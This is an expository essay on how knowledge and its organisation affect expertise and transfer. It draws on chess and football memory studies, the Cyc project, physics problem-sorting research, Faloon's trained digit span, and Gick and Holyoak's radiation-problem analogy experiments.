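Adults usually know more than children and also have better memories, so it is hard to tell which advantage makes them remember more. In 1978 the psychologist Michelene Chi separated the two by comparing children who played chess well with adults who did not. The children remembered chess positions better, though the adults remembered more digits. Schneider, in *Domain-specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, reports a larger version of the experiment that included skilled and unskilled players among both children (about 12 years old) and adults (about 26).

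| Group | Pieces recalled from game positions | Pieces recalled from a random position | Digits remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, novices | 4.95 | 3.25 | 5.75 |
| Children, experts | 8.78 | 5.00 | 6.25 |
| Adults, novices | 4.58 | 2.70 | 7.05 |
| Adults, experts | 7.10 | 3.60 | 7.65 |

Skill but not age affected memory for game positions, while age but not skill affected memory for digits. Among novice children, age and school achievement predicted how many pieces they remembered. Among expert children, neither did, but the amount and intensity of their practice accounted for almost 40% of the differences between them.

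Schneider, Joachim Körkel and Franz Weinert then asked whether knowledge could make up for low aptitude scores. They gave a story about a football match to German pupils in the third, fifth and seventh grades, some of whom knew a lot about football and some little. The third-graders who knew football recalled significantly more of the story than the seventh-graders who did not, so knowledge more than made up for a four-year gap in age and schooling. It also seems to have made up for low aptitude. Among children with similar knowledge, those with high aptitude scores did not recall significantly more than those with low scores, and were no more likely to draw correct inferences from the story or notice its contradictions. Schneider and Körkel tested the same children a year later, and aptitude still made no significant difference.

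Others had similar results with baseball. Carol Walker found that adults with low aptitude who knew a lot about baseball recalled more of a passage about a game than adults with high aptitude who knew little. Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie found that good readers who knew little about baseball recalled and summarised a passage no better than poor readers who also knew little.

These results are striking, but the task favours knowledge. Understanding a story about football is close to what football fans already do, and the children did not have to solve a new kind of problem. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that aptitude had no effect. Aptitude might have mattered most in how easily the children acquired their knowledge, which the results do not show. Schneider warns that young children are novices at most of what schools teach, and that general ability and memory strategies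 may matter more than knowledge in the early years.

Besides knowing more facts, the football experts were better than the novices at telling which parts of the story were important. They also remembered the most important parts best, while the novices remembered important and unimportant parts equally well. Schneider concludes that how people organise their knowledge matters much more than how much they know. Research on how experts sort physics problems develops this point.

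Schneider also reviews experiments on how knowledge and deliberate methods of remembering interact. David Bjorklund and colleagues asked children aged seven, nine and eleven to name everyone in their class, and all three age groups did equally well. Telling children to go through the class by where people sat made their answers more orderly, but it did not help them remember more names because they already knew their classmates so well.

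A method did help with less familiar material, but how much depended on knowledge. Mitchell Rabinowitz gave second- and fifth-graders lists of words and told some of the children to group the words by category. Grouping improved recall more for typical members of a category, such as "cat" and "horse", than for less typical ones, such as "fox" and "goat". Knowledge can also lead to a method. Deborah Best and Peter Ornstein found that third-graders who had learned a list with obvious categories went on to look for categories in a list where they were hard to see. In this small case, children picked up a method from familiar material and used it on unfamiliar material. People who see expertise as a large store of knowledge tend to doubt that this happens.

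### General ability still counts in chess

In 1996 Gobet and Simon wrote that the few studies of chess players' general abilities had found no advantage over other people, and no link between those abilities and skill at chess. Later evidence has overturned this. In *Checking the academic selection argument* (2017), Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, including Gobet, combined studies comparing chess players with non-players and found that the players did better on tests of cognitive skills related to intelligence.

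Scientists and mathematicians score well on intelligence tests, but universities select them partly by exams, so the scores might reflect who was admitted rather than what the work requires. Researchers compared chess players with non-players because nobody has to pass an exam to play chess. The players scored higher, but the comparison does not show why, since clever people may be more likely to take up the game. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2016) looked at differences in skill among players and found modest positive correlations with several abilities, including fluid reasoning.

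Both findings are compatible with the football results. General ability may help people acquire a large store of patterns, or handle situations those patterns don't cover, and still make little difference to how well they remember familiar material. Chess gives strong evidence that a master needs such a store, but it does not show that everyone could acquire one equally easily.

### The knowledge principle

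AI researchers reached a similar view by building programs. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, first presented in 1987 and published at greater length in 1991, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum proposed the knowledge principle, which states that a program performs at a high level primarily because of "the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear" on its field. They stressed "specific" because they thought very little knowledge can be made general enough to apply across fields without losing most of its power.

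Their best example was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the number of structures it had to consider fell as its makers added knowledge:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| The limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
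| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

At this point, first principles let Dendral rule out only about a sixth of the remaining structures, while the rules for one laboratory technique ruled out all but one. With a single structure left, the quality of the program's search no longer mattered. But the chemists and programmers had already noticed which knowledge was relevant to this kind of problem and adapted it into rules the program could apply at once. Dendral therefore shows how useful specific knowledge is once someone has prepared it for use.

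Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that programs of this kind failed badly outside their field. A skin disease program might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. They thought a program in an unexpected situation would need to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with something from a distant field. On this view, reuse plays a large part in intelligence. But they did not think reuse required new methods. They proposed that "Knowledge is All There Is", because strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge that a standard program can apply.

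Because that definition counts methods as knowledge, nobody can show that a system needs a method as well as knowledge. Any method it turns out to need is counted as part of the store. But we can still test whether AI researchers already had the methods they needed and lacked only facts.

### What became of Cyc

Lenat tested this with Cyc, a project he began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand in formal logic. He and Feigenbaum predicted that fewer than a million entries would bring a significant improvement, and that this would take about ten years, $50 million and 200 person-years of work. After that, they expected the program to learn faster by reading, and eventually by making its own discoveries.

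By 1995, the team had put about 100 person-years into the project and written about a million axioms, Lenat reported in *CYC*. By 2023 the project had taken 2,000 person-years, ten times the original estimate, and Cyc held tens of millions of assertions. The later figures come from *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

The same paper describes how hard it was to use so much knowledge. A general theorem prover could in principle draw conclusions from any of Cyc's assertions, but it was extremely slow. The team therefore wrote special reasoning programs, each of which handles one kind of question quickly. One handles questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and so on, so this program works out all such chains beforehand and looks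 up the answer. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

This growth counts against the idea that facts were all that was missing. Cyc could not have worked at a useful speed without the special reasoners, and they took a great deal of invention, though Lenat could answer that they are knowledge too, as his definition allows. Good organisation also saved a lot of storage. Cyc would have needed about 100 million rules to record that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, the team gave it the biologists' classification of species and one rule, that two groups share no members unless one falls within the other.

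Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat* (2023), called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Yuxi Liu, in a harsher obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the total cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

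Cyc had tens of millions of sound assertions and a working means of drawing conclusions from them, but it did not achieve general intelligence. This failure does not refute the view that intelligence requires a large store of knowledge, because Cyc may have had the wrong kind. Its designers wrote down rules one at a time in logic, while a chess master learns patterns from thousands of games. Large language models have since acquired broad knowledge from text without the hand-written foundation that Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought a program would need before it could learn much by reading.

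### Sweller's case against teaching general skills

The educational psychologist John Sweller applied the chess studies to schools. He argued that if a chess master's advantage lies in thousands of remembered positions, a mathematician's probably lies in remembered problems and solutions, and schools should teach those. In 2010, he wrote with Richard Clark and Paul Kirschner that teaching general problem-solving skills can't replace teaching mathematics or usefully add to it. They pointed out that teachers had recommended general strategies for half a century, such as George Pólya's advice to think of a similar problem, but no controlled experiments had shown that teaching these strategies made people better at solving problems.

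In a later paper with André Tricot, Sweller added that people acquire general strategies without instruction, much as they learn to speak their first language. If so, teaching these strategies would be pointless even though people need them. This claim is about what schools can usefully teach, and it does not affect the view that knowledge is valuable to intelligence only with a way to reuse it.

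Sweller's own experiments support teaching by example. In 1985 he and Graham Cooper had some students study worked solutions to algebra problems while others solved the problems themselves. Those who studied the solutions spent less time on them, and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. But they did no better than the other students on problems with a different structure, which fits Sweller's view that learners acquire specific patterns but is also a limitation of the method.

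Pólya's advice shows why his argument is partly right, since a student who knows no similar problem cannot follow the advice. But the reminder might help a lot if the student knows a similar problem and has not thought of it. The chess studies do not address whether people can learn to remind themselves. Experience without good trials is also weaker evidence than good trials that found no effect.

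### Knowledge as a part of measured intelligence

Psychologists who design intelligence tests have long counted knowledge as part of what they measure. Raymond Cattell, who distinguished fluid from crystallised intelligence, thought that people build up crystallised intelligence by using fluid intelligence to learn. Later researchers combined his work with that of John Horn and John Carroll in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which Fourati (2025) describes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The model puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow this model.

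The model is based on correlations between test scores. *Continual Learning*, a commentary on the model's use in AI, points out that it describes how scores vary together without explaining why. So even if the model is right and someone who knows more scores higher, the strict reading could still hold. People who learn easily will tend to know more words, so a vocabulary test could be a good sign of intelligence even if the words themselves contributed nothing to it.

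Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted the model to machines in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they divide this into ten abilities worth 10 points each. Three of these abilities concern stored knowledge. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored nine out of ten for general knowledge, zero for long-term memory storage and four for long-term memory retrieval. "Storage" means the ability to keep learning from experience, so a system can have a huge store of knowledge and still score zero. "Retrieval" covers how fluently a system produces ideas from what it knows, and whether it avoids making things up.

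Separate scores for knowledge, retrieval and reasoning show that a machine can be strong in one and weak in another, but none of the tests quite measures reuse. The knowledge questions are direct requests for a fact, such as the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, like those in a vocabulary exam. The retrieval tests specify what to look for. The reasoning tests use problems that learned patterns alone cannot solve. A system could do well on all of these and still fail to recall a relevant fact without being asked for it. Researchers also disagree about how to classify retrieval. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) groups it with acquired knowledge, as part of crystallised intelligence.

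Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to adding up the scores, because a system can earn nine points for speed while retaining nothing new from one session to the next. Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that even a system with a total score of 90 would have a kind of amnesia if it scored zero for storage, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

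Whether to average the scores for knowledge and retrieval by adding or multiplying them depends on whether knowledge has any value without retrieval. Suppose a system scores 90% for knowledge and 40% for retrieval. The ordinary average is 65%, and the geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 60%. If retrieval falls to zero, the ordinary average is still 45%, because knowledge contributes half its score even though the system cannot retrieve any of it. The geometric mean is zero, which is the right result if knowledge counts only when the system can retrieve it. Fourati proposes a measure based on a range of such averages, which penalises a serious weakness in any one ability more heavily than the ordinary average does.

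## The view that the organisation of knowledge is the method of reuse

Schneider concluded from the football studies that how people organise their knowledge matters more than how much of it they have. Some researchers go further and think that storing and reusing knowledge are inseparable, because the way a person learns something largely determines when it will come to mind. The pupil who learned the French for "receipt" as the answer to a translation question associates the word with such questions, and so is less likely to recall it at a till than someone who learned it at one in Lyon. If so, the pupil's best remedy is to learn the word again in a shop or a similar setting.

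### Knowledge that includes the conditions for its use

Psychologists often write such knowledge as a rule, in which the IF half describes a kind of situation and the THEN half gives something to do in it. A student can recite "Mechanical energy stays constant where there is no friction." The rule "If there is no friction and the question asks for a speed, set the energy at the start equal to the energy at the end" contains much the same physics, but a student who has learned it in this form has also learned when to use it.

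Such IF-THEN rules avoid Ryle's regress of maxims if the person recognises the IF half directly, as a chess master recognises a familiar position, rather than consulting it as a further piece of advice. This view agrees with the chess research on that point but differs on the quantity of knowledge. On this view, two people could know the same facts and be able to do very different things with them, and nobody could raise the chance that a person finds and applies a fact without changing how that person holds it.

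### How physicists sort problems

The best-known evidence comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) typed 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook onto separate cards. Eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted the cards into groups by how they would solve the problems. They had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the answers first.

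The experts (doctoral students) made 8.4 piles on average and the novices (undergraduates) 8.6, and people in both groups made nearly the same piles as before when they sorted the cards again. The experts were slower, taking about 45 seconds per problem against the novices' 30. The large difference was in what the problems in a pile had in common. The table counts problems by the label people gave the pile, out of 192 for each group (eight people with 24 problems each). A dash means that no more than one person in the group used the label.

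| Label for the pile | Experts' problems | Novices' problems |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law | 36 | – |
| Energy principles | 33 | – |
| Momentum principles | 30 | 6 |
| Angular motion | 18 | 39 |
| Springs | 2 | 17 |
| Inclined planes | – | 15 |

The experts mostly sorted problems by the law that solves them, and the novices by the objects in them. To check this, Chi and her co-workers wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. In one pair, identical except for the question, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. One version asks for the tension in the rope, which calls for an analysis of forces. The other asks how fast the man is moving when he lands, which is easiest to find by comparing energies. A novice put both in a pile he described as "always a block of some mass hanging down", while a physics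 professor put them in different piles. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by principle but then split the force problems according to whether they had springs, pulleys or slopes.

This second study reports only one person at each level, and the professor had already spent a lot of time thinking about the same problems for another task. An even smaller part of the work is the most useful for the present question. Two experts and two novices had three minutes each to say everything they could about problems involving, for example, an inclined plane, and the researchers rewrote what they said as IF–THEN rules. One expert's rules included "IF plane is smooth THEN use Conservation of Mechanical Energy". The novices knew plenty about inclined planes, including the angle, the mass of the block and the coefficients of friction. But none of their rules gave a method of solution in its THEN half,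 and in some that half was empty, as in "IF the block is at rest THEN". One novice did mention conservation of energy at the end, but only as a feature that a problem might have, so he knew of the principle but did not connect inclined planes with using it.

The novices also noticed the relevant words. When eight novices and eight experts (graduate students) circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, their choices overlapped heavily, and the novices circled nearly every word the experts did. But the experts drew more from those words. From "a block is dropped onto a spring", an expert inferred a "before and after situation" with no energy lost, a description that is not in the problem's text but leads directly to a method.

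In larger samples, it is less clear who counts as an expert. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave a similar sorting task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and found a large overlap between the better introductory students and physics graduate students. Years of study are evidently only a rough guide to how someone has organised a subject. This does not count against the view, which is about organisation rather than years of study, but it is a reason not to rely on a comparison between two groups of eight people.

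### The student who remembered 80 digits

Comparisons between experts and novices also don't show how the experts put their knowledge together. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase got round this by following a beginner, Steve Faloon, as he practised. Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped for. They measured his digit span, the number of random digits a person can repeat in order after hearing them once, which is about seven for most people. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), they and Faloon reported that his span had gone from 7 to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

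Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, describe how Faloon increased his digit span. An experimenter read out digits at one per second and Faloon repeated them. The next list was one digit longer if he got them right and one shorter if he made a mistake. After each list he said what had gone through his mind. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his span jumped by four standard deviations, and he first mentioned running times.

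Faloon, a good long-distance runner, heard 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups of digits don't make a possible time, so he later added ages and dates. For example, 896 became a very old man of 89.6, and 1943 was near the end of the Second World War. After 100 sessions he could code about 95% of the digits he heard.

Two experiments confirmed that the code was responsible. When the researchers gave him lists that contained no running times, his average span fell from 15.9 to 12.7, and on the first lists of that session it fell almost to where he had started. He partly recovered by improvising, for instance by turning 564 into a mile in 6:04 and making a mental note of the conversion. A few days later, on lists made up entirely of running times, his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

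The code cannot be the whole explanation, though. If each item in a span of seven held four digits, Faloon would have stopped at 28. Chase and Ericsson thought the real limit was nearer 16, because people can reliably keep only three or four groups in order. Faloon reached 80 digits, in 22 groups. He used what they called a retrieval structure, a fixed arrangement of places in long-term memory. Before each list began, he decided how to divide it into groups of four and three digits, and how to combine those into larger groups and the larger groups into clusters. He then attached each running time to its place, and later used the place to recall the time.

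Another student's results show how much this mattered. She invented a code at least as ingenious as Faloon's, in which 9365342 was 3.42 in the afternoon of 3 September 1965, but she grouped the digits in whatever way occurred to her at the time. She matched his progress up to about 18 digits, stayed there for weeks, then lost interest and stopped. Her limit was close to the maximum of 16 digits that Chase and Ericsson had calculated for a code alone. They also taught Faloon's whole system to a second long-distance runner, who after about 75 hours was slightly ahead of Faloon at the same stage.

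After three months of practice with digits, Faloon's span for letters had not grown, and he could repeat about six consonants, like anybody else. His code didn't help with letters, because a string of consonants doesn't suggest a time for the mile. Chase and Ericsson thought his retrieval structure worked well only with the codes he had practised, although one might expect it to hold letters as easily as digits.

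Faloon's case is a clear example of a person building in retrieval cues while learning. He stored each group of numbers with a cue that would later help him recall it, so he didn't have to search his memory at the end of a list for whatever numbers he had heard recently, which would have been hopeless. The speed of his recall also followed this arrangement. When the researchers named a group and asked which one came next, he took 4.4 seconds on average if both belonged to the same larger group, and 10.1 seconds if they belonged to different ones.

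This may be only limited evidence for the general view, because Faloon was remembering digits for a few minutes, which is very different from noticing that an old idea bears on a new problem. The method of loci also gives some support to the opposing view that the method of reuse is separable from the knowledge. A person imagines placing items along a familiar route, such as the rooms of a house, and then mentally walks the route to collect them. This works for almost any list of concrete things. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, a 1987 study, taught this method and a code of historical dates and concrete nouns to two people with average memory spans, and trained them to memorise and reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits. They had the retrieval structure before they had any of the material. But the method does not help with a list that someone has already stored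 in another way, so a learner has to apply even this fairly general method at the time of learning.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

Psychologists who study expertise call narrowness like Faloon's routine expertise. In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate on familiar tasks, from adaptive experts, who can also devise new procedures for unfamiliar tasks because they understand why the old ones work. The usual illustration is a pair of sushi chefs, one who makes the same few pieces perfectly every night and one who keeps inventing new menus. The first chef may be making the same pieces only because customers want them, however.

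Hatano and Inagaki thought that people's surroundings strongly influence which kind of expert they become. People who meet a lot of variation have to adjust their skills, and so learn what depends on what. People are freer to experiment when the stakes of each performance are lower. Some cultures value understanding a skill, while others care mainly about efficiency.

*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* mentions a study of Brazilian bookmakers that fits the distinction. All of them handled routine bets in much the same way, but those with more schooling were better at working out what to do with unusual ones. The study didn't control how much schooling each bookmaker had, so schooling may not have caused the difference. Still, a test of only routine bets would have shown no benefit from schooling.

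The distinction between routine and adaptive expertise complicates the view that organisation is the method of reuse. A routine expert's knowledge is very well organised, with precise conditions and quick access. The people who learned the recipe in the water-jar experiment also had a proper IF–THEN rule, but its IF half covered some problems that had a simpler solution. Knowledge is therefore well organised only for some purpose, and an arrangement that suits one range of problems can get in the way outside it. Adaptive experts seem to have organised their knowledge around reasons, which apply more widely than procedures do.

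### Judging learning by what it prepares people to learn

An ordinary exam is a poor way to test whether the organisation of knowledge affects how people cope with the unfamiliar. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz pointed out that nearly all transfer experiments give people a new problem with no books, no colleagues and no chance to try something and revise it. They call this sequestered problem solving, because the participants are isolated like a jury, and blame it for much of the pessimism about transfer. Employers want recruits who will learn quickly from the manuals and people around them, and don't expect them to know everything on the first day. Bransford and Schwartz propose judging earlier learning in the same way, by how well it prepares a person to learn from new resources.

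They illustrate this with a study by their colleague Kay Burgess, who asked fifth-graders and college students, none of whom had studied the subject, to write a plan for saving the bald eagle in their state. The college students spelled better, but both groups' plans were useless. No college student, for example, mentioned the danger that eagle chicks will imprint on the humans who feed them. As a test of direct application, the study suggested that the college students' extra years of education had achieved nothing.

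Burgess then asked what they would want to find out. The fifth-graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, what preys on their young, and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. When a group of school principals tried the exercise later, all but one, who had taught biology, also produced unworkable plans. But the principals distrusted their own ideas, began looking things up, and asked how to keep the local community behind the project, which few students had asked.

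The college students had what the philosopher of education Harry Broudy called "knowing with". He thought that, besides "knowing that" and "knowing how", people "know with" what they have learned, meaning that it shapes what they notice and ask even when they can't recall the facts or apply them. If Broudy was right, some knowledge that looks inert is in use all the time. The eagle study is weak evidence for this, because the college students were at least eight years older as well as better educated, and nobody checked whether their better questions led them to better plans.

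Schwartz and Martin supplied the missing step in 2004 with an experiment on ninth-graders learning statistics. Some students tried to invent their own method of comparing scores from different scales, for example to decide which of two athletes in different events broke a record by more. Others learned a method from the teacher and practised it. Later, some students in each group took a test that included a worked example they could learn from, and the rest took a version without it.

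The students who had tried to invent a method did better on the hard transfer problem at the end, but only when the test included a worked example. Without it, the two groups did equally well. An ordinary test, which has no worked example, would therefore have missed the benefit of letting students struggle, which was that they learned more from the next explanation. Classroom teachers later ran the lessons themselves and got the same results.

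In *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) taught density and similar ideas to 128 adolescents using sets of cases that differed in chosen ways. In one set, different companies packed clowns into buses. Half the students learned the formula for density first and then practised it on the cases. The other half had to invent an index of how crowded the clowns were, and learned the formula afterwards. Both groups could use the formula on word problems, but the inventors better understood that density is a ratio, and more of them found the ratio in an unrelated topic, the stiffness of springs. Their explanation is that students who already have a formula treat each case as another sum, and have no reason to look for what the cases share. Comparing cases may work here as comparing stories does in research on analogy, where it can leave people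 with a schema.

In *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer*, Dan Schwartz says that students who seem to have forgotten a lesson often still remember it but cannot tell which of the concepts they know applies.

Later experimenters found that students learned more from a lesson if they first studied a worked solution than if they first tried to invent one. According to an article in TIE, a publication for international schools, the researchers' explanation is that worked solutions help people organise their basic knowledge in more useful ways. In both conditions, the learners who succeeded were those who had noticed the critical features of the idea. The result counts against invention as a teaching method and agrees with Sweller's results on worked examples. It counts less against the view about organisation, because supporters of each method say that theirs organises knowledge better.

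This kind of preparation may also be quite specific. In *Preparation for Future Conceptual Learning*, Edelsbrunner, Schumacher and colleagues (2024) describe the long-term effects of early physics lessons as specific to their content, which does not support the hope that learning one thing well prepares people to learn anything.

### What would count against the view

Both sides of a dispute can appeal to better organisation, which ought to worry anyone who holds this view. Suppose a student knows the law of conservation of energy and fails to use it. A defender of the view would say the student had organised the law badly, but this explains nothing if the only evidence of bad organisation is the failure itself. If the student had used the law, the defender could credit good organisation by the same circular reasoning, so no experiment could count against the view. Lenat and Feigenbaum's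 slogan that knowledge is all there is had the same weakness.

To test this view, researchers need to measure how people's knowledge is organised before anyone attempts the new problem. Sorting tasks are the obvious way to do this, but they have a flaw. Chi and her co-workers asked people to group problems by how they would solve them, so the groups partly reflected who already knew how. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, came closer by measuring organisation and problem solving separately. They asked people to judge whether pairs of mechanics problems had similar solutions, and they also tested how well novices solved problems. Among novices with the same amount of experience, those who judged similarity by principle tended to be better solvers. The result could have gone the other way, so it gives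 the view some support. But it is a correlation, and something else, such as general ability, might make a student good at both. Misleading surface resemblances also harmed the experts' judgements, so organisation is a matter of degree even among physicists.

Another option is to stop using the expert's categories. The Learning Scientists' 2026 post *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* discusses work by the psychologist David Menendez in which learners' own sense of the similarity between two things predicted whether they would transfer what they had learned from one to the other. A teacher could measure this perceived similarity before the transfer test, without assuming that the learner has the right answer.

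Timing is even more objective. Early in Faloon's training, one experimenter marked where his groups of digits began and ended using only his pauses and intonation, while another used Faloon's account of his own thinking. They agreed almost perfectly, and neither needed to know whether he had got the digits right. Chase and Simon had used pauses in the same way to find chess players' chunks. Unfortunately, it is hard to imagine an equivalent for someone's understanding of natural selection, which people do not recall in a fixed order with pauses between the parts.

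Testing students' memory of the teaching materials may be the most practical compromise. Schwartz and his co-workers asked their students to redraw the clown worksheet from memory and checked whether the drawings kept the ratio of clowns to space. The students who had invented an index preserved more of it. This kind of test shows what a student took from the cases without setting a new problem.

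A proper test would teach two groups the same facts in different arrangements, confirm that both could state the facts equally well, measure the arrangement by one of these methods, and then set an unfamiliar problem. A third group would learn the facts in the ordinary way and then practise a general habit, such as asking what each new problem resembles. If that group caught up while its members still sorted problems as they had before, a teacher could add the method of reuse later, and the view would be wrong. If the habit helped only those whose sorting also changed, the result would support the view. None of the experiments described here included such a group. Experimenters have often used a simpler test, in which they give people a hint.

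## Do people use relevant knowledge without being prompted?

A hint makes a good test because the experimenter taught participants the relevant knowledge a few minutes earlier and so knows they have it. Those who succeed only after the hint had not noticed that the knowledge was relevant. Psychologists have run versions of this test for decades, many of them with the same medical problem.

### The doctor and the general

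A patient has an inoperable malignant stomach tumour. The doctor has rays that will destroy the tumour if they reach it all at once at high intensity, but at that intensity they also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. At low intensity they affect neither the tissue nor the tumour. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. None is strong enough to damage the tissue it crosses, but their effects add up where they meet. Gick and Holyoak (1980) report in *Analogical Problem Solving* that when the psychologist Karl Duncker, who devised the problem, tried it on 42 people, only two gave this answer, both after prompting. More suggested sending the rays down the oesophagus (29%) or clearing a path by some kind of operation (40%), which the problem rules out. People don't seem to think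 of rays as something they can divide. More people found the answer when Duncker wrote "particles" instead of "rays".

Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with the same solution. A dictator rules a small country from a central fortress, with many roads radiating from it. A general's army is large enough to capture the fortress if it attacks all at once, but the dictator has mined the roads so that small groups can pass safely and any large force will set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress together.

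| The general | The doctor |
|---|---|
| A fortress in the middle of a country | A tumour inside a body |
| An army | Rays |
| A large force on one road sets off the mines | Strong rays on one path destroy healthy tissue |
| A small group gets through but cannot take the fortress | Weak rays do no harm but do not affect the tumour |
| Small groups take different roads and arrive together | Weak rays come from different directions and meet |

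Gick and Holyoak suggest that a person matches the military story to the medical problem by starting from a shared relation, such as the fortress and the tumour both being in the middle of something. The person then pairs the fortress with the tumour and expects them to keep playing the same part. Once the general is paired with the doctor and the army with the rays, "the general divides the army" becomes "the doctor divides the rays". The match is imperfect, because the mines threaten the army whereas the rays themselves do the damage, and nothing in the medical problem corresponds to the roads radiating from the fortress like the spokes of a wheel. The solution also needs adapting, since an army can simply split up but a doctor may need several machines.

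### Using the story when told to

In the first three of their five experiments, Gick and Holyoak told people that the story might help and let them reread it. They wanted to know whether people could use such a distant analogy at all.

Experiment I had 40 students, ten in each of four groups, who thought aloud as they worked. All ten who read the fortress story found the converging-rays solution, though three needed a reminder to go back to the story. None of the ten who read no story found it. The other two groups read versions with different endings. In one, the general found a road without mines, and 70% of the students who read it suggested an open passage to the stomach, compared with 20% of everyone else. In the other, the general dug a tunnel, and 80% of its readers suggested some kind of operation, compared with 43% of everyone else. The students tended to carry over whichever solution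 they had read, including one that broke the rules of the problem.

One student gave a different source for the answer, an advertisement he remembered about repairing the broken filament of an expensive light bulb by aiming lasers at it from several angles, which left the glass intact. He also knew that the tumour resembled the fortress, so it is unclear which analogy came to him first.

Experiment II used printed booklets so that no experimenter could lead people to the answer. Of those who read the fortress story, 76% gave a complete or partial version of the converging solution, compared with 8% of those who read no story. A third group read about a general who splits up an army in the same way to hold a parade that the whole country can see at once. This story has the same solution but a different problem, and 49% of its readers succeeded. Having a good analogy also narrowed people's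 thinking. Only 2% of those who read the fortress story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28% of those who read no story.

In Experiment III, 45 students had to solve the general's problem themselves before trying the doctor's. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, 41% then found the converging-rays solution, compared with 13% of the others. The 41% is well below the 76% who succeeded when the story supplied the general's solution. The students proposed about three plans each for the general, so the useful one was often mixed in with others.

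### Taking the hint away

In Experiment IV, 27 people memorised three stories for what they took to be a test of recall. The fortress story came second, between one about wine merchants and one about identical twins. After a short break, they tried the radiation problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92%) solved it. They gave the other 15 no hint, and three (20%) solved it. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one person in 15 noticed the connection. The two groups had recalled similar amounts of the fortress story, about 32 and 34 of its 43 details.

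Experiment V left out the two irrelevant stories, and everyone got the hint at the end. One group read the fortress story and then tried the problem. A second group worked on the problem for ten minutes, memorised the story, and went back to the problem. A third did the same with an irrelevant story, to test whether a break alone would help.

| When people found the solution | Story, then problem (17 people) | Problem, story, problem (20) | Problem, irrelevant story, problem (10) |
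|---|---|---|---|
| Before any story | – | 10% | 10% |
| After the story, with no hint | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| After the hint | 35% | 30% | 0% |
| Never | 24% | 25% | 90% |

People in the second group had an unsolved problem fresh in mind when they memorised a story containing its solution, but they were no more likely to notice the connection than people who read the story first.

Psychologists usually summarize these experiments as Pedone (2001) does, reporting that about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it after reading the story, and about another 50% solve it after getting a hint. The first two figures are close to the 1980 results. In the groups that got no hint, 17 of the 50 people who had not already solved the problem did so after reading the story (34%). The third figure is rougher. In Experiment IV, which compared separate groups, the solution rate was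 72 percentage points higher with the hint, but in Experiment V just 32% of those who read the fortress story solved the problem only after the hint. The summary also covers experiments from 1983, and *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) puts the typical total after a hint at about 75%.

Holyoak and Koh add that if 10% would have solved the problem anyway, only about 20% used the story unprompted. The same subtraction suggests that the story could help about 65% of people, so fewer than a third of them used it without a hint. Even that share may be too high, because the story came just before the problem and some participants may have guessed that the experimenter meant them to connect the two. In the replication Bauernschmidt reports in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, people who read the story and got no hint did no better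 than people who had never read it.

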